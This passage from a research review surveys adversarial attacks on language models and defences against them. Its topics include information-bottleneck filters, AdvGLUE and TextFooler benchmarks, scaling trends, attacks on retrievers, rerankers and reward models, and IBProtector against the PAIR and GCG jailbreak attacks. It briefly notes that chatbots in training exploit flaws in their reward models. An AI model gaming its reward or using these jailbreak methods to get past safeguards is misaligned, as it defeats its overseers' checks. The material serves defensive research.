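Some bottleneck models do keep part of their advantage under strong attacks. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tested image classifiers with AutoAttack, one of the two attack collections that Korshunova and colleagues used. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 0%, a plain variational bottleneck 18.6%, and the paper's method, CausalIB, 28.7%. CausalIB adds noise to the internal features and penalises the model when different noise samples change its output inconsistently. Clean accuracy was 91.9% for the plain bottleneck and 88.1% for the ordinary network.

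The 18.6% is close to the 15.8% of Korshunova and colleagues' best network, so a small real gain on CIFAR-10 is plausible. Adversarial training did much better under a 20-step gradient attack. It scored 61.2%, compared with 22.8% for the plain bottleneck and 35.9% for CausalIB, although its clean accuracy was only 85.4%.

Hua and colleagues also checked CausalIB for gradient obfuscation, but their checks closely resemble those that Popovic and colleagues found insufficient. Hua and colleagues' results for the plain bottleneck also include a warning sign of obfuscation. A single-step black-box attack reduced its accuracy to 39.4%, while the white-box version, which uses more information about the model, reduced it only to 41.9%.

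Other researchers combine bottlenecks with adversarial training. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) built on a method that trains a small student network to imitate a larger, adversarially trained teacher. They added a second teacher trained only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their joint method raised clean accuracy from 83.3% to 84.0%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed almost the same (51.8% and 51.9%).

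This is useful if it holds up across training runs, but it is weak evidence for compression. In place of the compression term, the method penalises the squared difference between the student's and the teachers' features, and it never calculates mutual information. If the student copied those features exactly, the penalty would be zero, however much information they contained. Takahashi and colleagues themselves cite researchers who found that robustness in such systems comes from adversarial training and that the student acquires it through imitation.

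A discrete bottleneck would make the amount of compression much easier to establish. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies one to networks that identify the type of a radio signal. Vector quantisation replaces each internal vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. With 512 entries, each vector can carry at most 9 bits, so the limit is known without estimation. But small changes to the input usually leave the chosen entry the same, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. A weak attack could therefore easily make such a model look more robust than it is.

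## Do these methods matter for newer and larger models?

Newer pretrained models do much better than BERT on AdvGLUE, the fixed set of human-checked adversarial texts, where the choice of model matters more than any defence. But when TextFooler attacks newer encoders directly, they fail almost as often as BERT. Larger models aren't reliably more robust. Repeated adversarial training helps, at least against attacks similar to the ones in training. IBProtector, a filter that applies the information bottleneck to chat models, works well against a fixed set of attacks but much less well when the attacker adapts to it.

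### Does the pretrained model matter more than the defence?

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested large versions of six pretrained models on AdvGLUE. The six included ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers share one set of parameters, and T5, a Google model that writes its answers as text. The last two columns give accuracy on two of the benchmark's categories.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | AdvGLUE | Misspellings | ANLI examples |
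|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 31.96% | 13.47% |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 45.12% | 26.94% |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 57.19% | 16.58% |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 67.94% | 17.10% |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 67.61% | 26.94% |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 74.87% | 22.80% |

Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa raised the AdvGLUE average by 10.7 points, while the best defence in the same tests, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5. Ordinary GLUE scores did not reliably indicate robustness, since ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score but came second from last on AdvGLUE.

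The comparison is a little unfair to BERT and RoBERTa, because the automatically altered texts all had to fool earlier copies of those two models. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa may lead partly because they make different mistakes. But ELECTRA also differs from those copies, and it still scored below RoBERTa because of its results on the inference tasks MNLI and RTE. It scored 23.03% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%.

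Direct attacks avoid this bias and show much smaller differences. Wang and Lin attacked smaller versions of three of these models, together with the newer BGE-M3. The table gives the results without any defence.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MR, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 3.94% |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 93.79% | 7.80% | 31.52% | 6.75% |
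| DeBERTa | 184 million | 95.22% | 8.57% | 39.65% | 9.94% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 93.36% | 6.59% | 38.00% | 5.16% |

The four models score within 2 points of each other on SST-2 under TextFooler, although BGE-M3 has five times as many parameters as BERT. TextFooler's loose default limits on synonyms may let it change a model's prediction for almost any short review. Under TextBugger, which relies more on misspellings, the gap between BERT and DeBERTa is 11.6 points.

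Adversarial training on embeddings was no more useful for BGE-M3, a newer model, than for older ones. PGD left the model's accuracy under TextFooler at 6.59%, and FreeLB lowered it to 6.43%.

Training a model on another dataset first has mixed effects on robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), one such step raised BERT's clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 26.0% to 29.0%. Under A2T, which ranks words by gradients, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 54.2%.

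### ModernBERT and large language models

ModernBERT, released in late 2024, is an updated version of BERT. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes an adversarially trained ModernBERT detector of AI-written text. After synonym replacement, the detector still scored a random AI-written text higher than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. But a usable detector must rarely flag human writing, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, this one detected only 53.3% of AI-written texts with a mixture of word changes and 51.2% of paraphrased ones. The rival defence also used ModernBERT, so the results don't show whether ModernBERT is more robust than BERT.

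Wang and Lin left large language models out of their benchmark because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 classified unaltered texts less accurately than the encoders did. However, in *PivotAttack* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model was more accurate than BERT on three of five classification datasets, though 15 points less accurate on one of the others.

Altered texts fool large models too. *SEP-Attack* (2026) presents a transfer attack that flipped 38.7% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers on AG News and 65.0% on Yelp. Llama's accuracy on unaltered texts was 81.6% on AG News and 94.2% on Yelp, so under attack it would have classified about 50% and 33% of all the texts correctly.

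In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 large language models on 576 texts from AdvGLUE and 38,054 from its successor, AdvGLUE++. They report that GPT-4o is susceptible to adversarial texts, particularly those based on MNLI. Wang and colleagues kept AdvGLUE's test set private, so the 576 texts probably come from the development set. That set has been public since 2021, so some models may have seen its texts and answers in training, which would inflate their scores.

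GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and much more capable models have replaced them, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does size help?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the effect of size more systematically. They fine-tuned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) as classifiers, using 20,000 examples per task. The tasks included detecting spam and judging the sentiment of IMDB reviews. The attacks added 10 or 25 word pieces to the end of the text without changing the original words. These additions are easier to spot than synonym swaps but much less likely to change the correct label.

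Howe and colleagues found that larger models were more robust only on some tasks. On IMDB, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. They also cite a 2024 study that found larger models somewhat more robust to a substitution attack.

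Adversarial training had a much larger and more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%.

Training DeBERTa on ready-made misspellings, by contrast, had helped much less. One likely reason is the repeated attacks on the current model. Another is that the attack always appends its pieces, so a model can learn to ignore the end of the text. The transfer tests on spam support the second explanation. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attack inserted its pieces 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted pieces at the beginning.

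Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but more computation. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

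*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures a similar trade-off for Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models took more resources to attack, but they weren't correspondingly harder to push into giving harmful answers.

### Filters, search and reward models

BERT-style models are still common where a system must process a lot of text at low cost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *RobustMask* that these models dominate most text ranking because larger models are slower and cost more to run. BERT-style models are also used as security filters. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based detector of attacks on websites, which resisted TextFooler and other black-box attacks reasonably well but did worse against a gradient-based one. Some altered web requests that get past such a filter may be harmless, because changing their words could also stop them from working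 as attacks.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested adversarial training on three kinds of model. Two are typical parts of a search system. The retriever, based on BERT, selects passages from a large collection, and the reranker, based on Qwen3 0.6B, puts the best ones in order. The third, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training.

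The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad answer until it outscores a good one, and may make up to 512 edits. In one attack, the replacement words come from ModernBERT. In another, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text, and any rise in the score counts as a success. The combined defence uses training on embedding perturbations, character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text. In the table, the figures in brackets are the average number of edits, and quality is the score on ordinary benchmarks.

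| Model | Training | Word swaps succeed | Inserted sentences succeed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 100% (33.9) | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever | PGD | 100% (36.2) | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Retriever | Combined | 100% (44.0) | 10.4% | 57.7 |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 93.8% (87.6) | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Reranker | PGD | 94.9% (90.9) | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Reranker | Combined | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 62.4 |
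| Reward model | Ordinary | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% | 63.3 |
| Reward model | PGD | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% | 63.3 |
| Reward model | Combined | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% | 62.9 |

Combined training made word swaps take more work but rarely prevented them. PGD had a smaller effect on robustness, but it slightly improved the quality of the retriever and the reranker, much as FreeLB improved ordinary GLUE scores. Only training on inserted text reliably protected against inserted sentences, so a defence against one kind of attack may do little against another.

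Tamber and colleagues found that smaller attack budgets can make models look more robust than they are, so they allowed many edits. But they count an attack as successful whenever the edited passage ranks first, even if dozens of replacements have made it relevant to the query. The success rates for word swaps may therefore be too high.

A chatbot in training can learn to exploit flaws in its reward model, much as an attacker would. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary reward models and with ones made robust by adversarial training, then had another AI model compare the resulting chatbots. It preferred the chatbots trained with the robust reward models by 4 to 7 percentage points.

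### A flawed guarantee for search rankings

RobustMask applies RanMASK's random masking to rerankers. It scores many copies of a document, each with different words hidden, and averages the scores. The aim is to guarantee that an attacker cannot move any lower-ranked document into the top ten by changing a limited share of its words.

Hiding words reduces performance on clean data only slightly. Liu and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, by averaging one divided by the rank of the first correct result. This score fell from 34.3% to 34.0% when they hid 30% of the words. An earlier certified method, which needs the attacker's synonym list, scored 31.9%.

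RobustMask also did well against actual attacks. Inserting the query into a document pushed it into BERT's top ten 92.9% of the time without a defence, 33.3% with 60% of the words hidden and 11.9% with 90% hidden. For a word-substitution attack, the figures were 78.6%, 33.3% and 23.8%. (The table's caption calls these defence success rates, but the text treats them as attack success rates.)

The guarantee itself is much less secure. Let $g(x)$ be the average score of document $x$ over masked copies that leave $k$ of its $T$ words visible, and let $x'$ be a version with up to $R$ words changed. Liu and colleagues state that

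$$g(x') - g(x) < \alpha\beta\Delta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\binom{T}{k}}, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}},$$

where $\beta$ is the average score of the altered document's masked copies. $\Delta$ is the share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible. The factor $\alpha$ is a mistake, because $\Delta$ already accounts for the probability of each mask.

Suppose a document has four words, each copy shows two, and the attacker changes one. The changed word is visible in three of the six possible copies. If the scores of those three rise from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0, the average rises from 0 to 0.5. But with $\alpha = 1/6$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the formula limits the rise to 0.083.

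The certification procedure uses this formula, so it doesn't establish the main claim that RobustMask certifies over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content. A safe version would drop $\alpha$ and set $\beta$ to its highest possible value, 1. For an average 58-word passage with 17 words changed and 90% hidden, the guarantee would then hold only if the tenth and eleventh results differed by about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and neighbouring results will rarely differ that much.

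### A bottleneck for chat models

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, but an attacker can disguise a request so that the model answers it. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced IBProtector, which filters a prompt before the chat model receives it. A small language model decides which word pieces to keep and replaces the others with full stops. Ideally, the harmful request is then clear enough for the chat model to refuse it, while an ordinary question keeps enough words to get a normal answer.

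If $X$ is the prompt, $X_{\text{sub}}$ the part that remains and $Y$ the desired response, the aim is to minimise

$$\alpha\,I(X;X_{\text{sub}}) - I(Y;X_{\text{sub}}).$$

For the second term, IBProtector trains the filter to make the desired response likely. It also penalises large differences between the chat model's word predictions for the original and filtered prompts. For the first term, the filter keeps each piece $t$ with probability $p_t$ and hides it with probability $q_t = 1 - p_t$, and training adds the penalty

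$$\mathcal{L}_M = \sum_t \left(p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{r} + q_t \ln\frac{q_t}{1-r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the target share of pieces to keep, normally 0.5. Another penalty discourages large jumps in $p_t$ between neighbouring pieces, so that the remaining text is less fragmented.

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_M$ limits how much the choice of pieces depends on the prompt, but it doesn't measure how much information remains, because the words that stay also carry information. If every piece has a 50% chance of staying, the penalty is zero, yet the filtered prompt still contains about half the original. The penalty is also the same whether a piece is kept with probability 0.1 or 0.9.

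Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector with Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, two chat models from 2023. The PAIR attack rewrites the request, and the GCG attack appends a string of odd-looking text to it. In the adaptive test, PAIR had up to 20 rounds to rewrite each of 50 requests with the defence in place. Of the other defences, SmoothLLM alters prompts at random and Semantic Smooth rewords them. The table gives attack success rates for Vicuna and then Llama 2, and the share of harmless questions that Vicuna answered.

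| Defence | PAIR, ready-made | GCG, ready-made | PAIR, adaptive | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% / 67.5% | 82.5% / 27.5% | 92% / 52% | 97.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 68.3% / 43.3% | 24.2% / 4.2% | 96% / 52% | 90.9% |
| Semantic Smooth | 20.0% / 40.8% | 1.7% / 10.0% | 86% / 44% | 95.7% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% / 16.7% | 1.7% / 0.8% | 52% / 36% | 96.5% |

IBProtector clearly beat SmoothLLM, so choosing which parts of a prompt to hide works better than altering prompts at random. With Vicuna, its lead over Semantic Smooth on ready-made attacks was negligible. On ready-made prompts from three attacks absent from its training data, IBProtector reduced the success rate from 88.6% to 18.9% with Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% with Llama 2.

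IBProtector was much less effective against adaptive attacks. With Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 52% of requests when it could adapt its prompts to the defence, compared with 19.2% when it used prompts made in advance. IBProtector still did better than the other filters, and the average number of rounds rose from 6 to nearly 16.

Increasing the weight $\alpha$ reduced attack success but also made the chat model answer far fewer harmless questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter depends on the chat model to recognise and refuse a harmful request once the disguise is removed. The filtered prompts aren't fluent and may confuse chat models other than the one used in training. Training also requires access to the chat model's gradients, and the filter and chat model must split text into tokens the same way. Liu and colleagues propose a reinforcement learning version for closed models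 but didn't test it.
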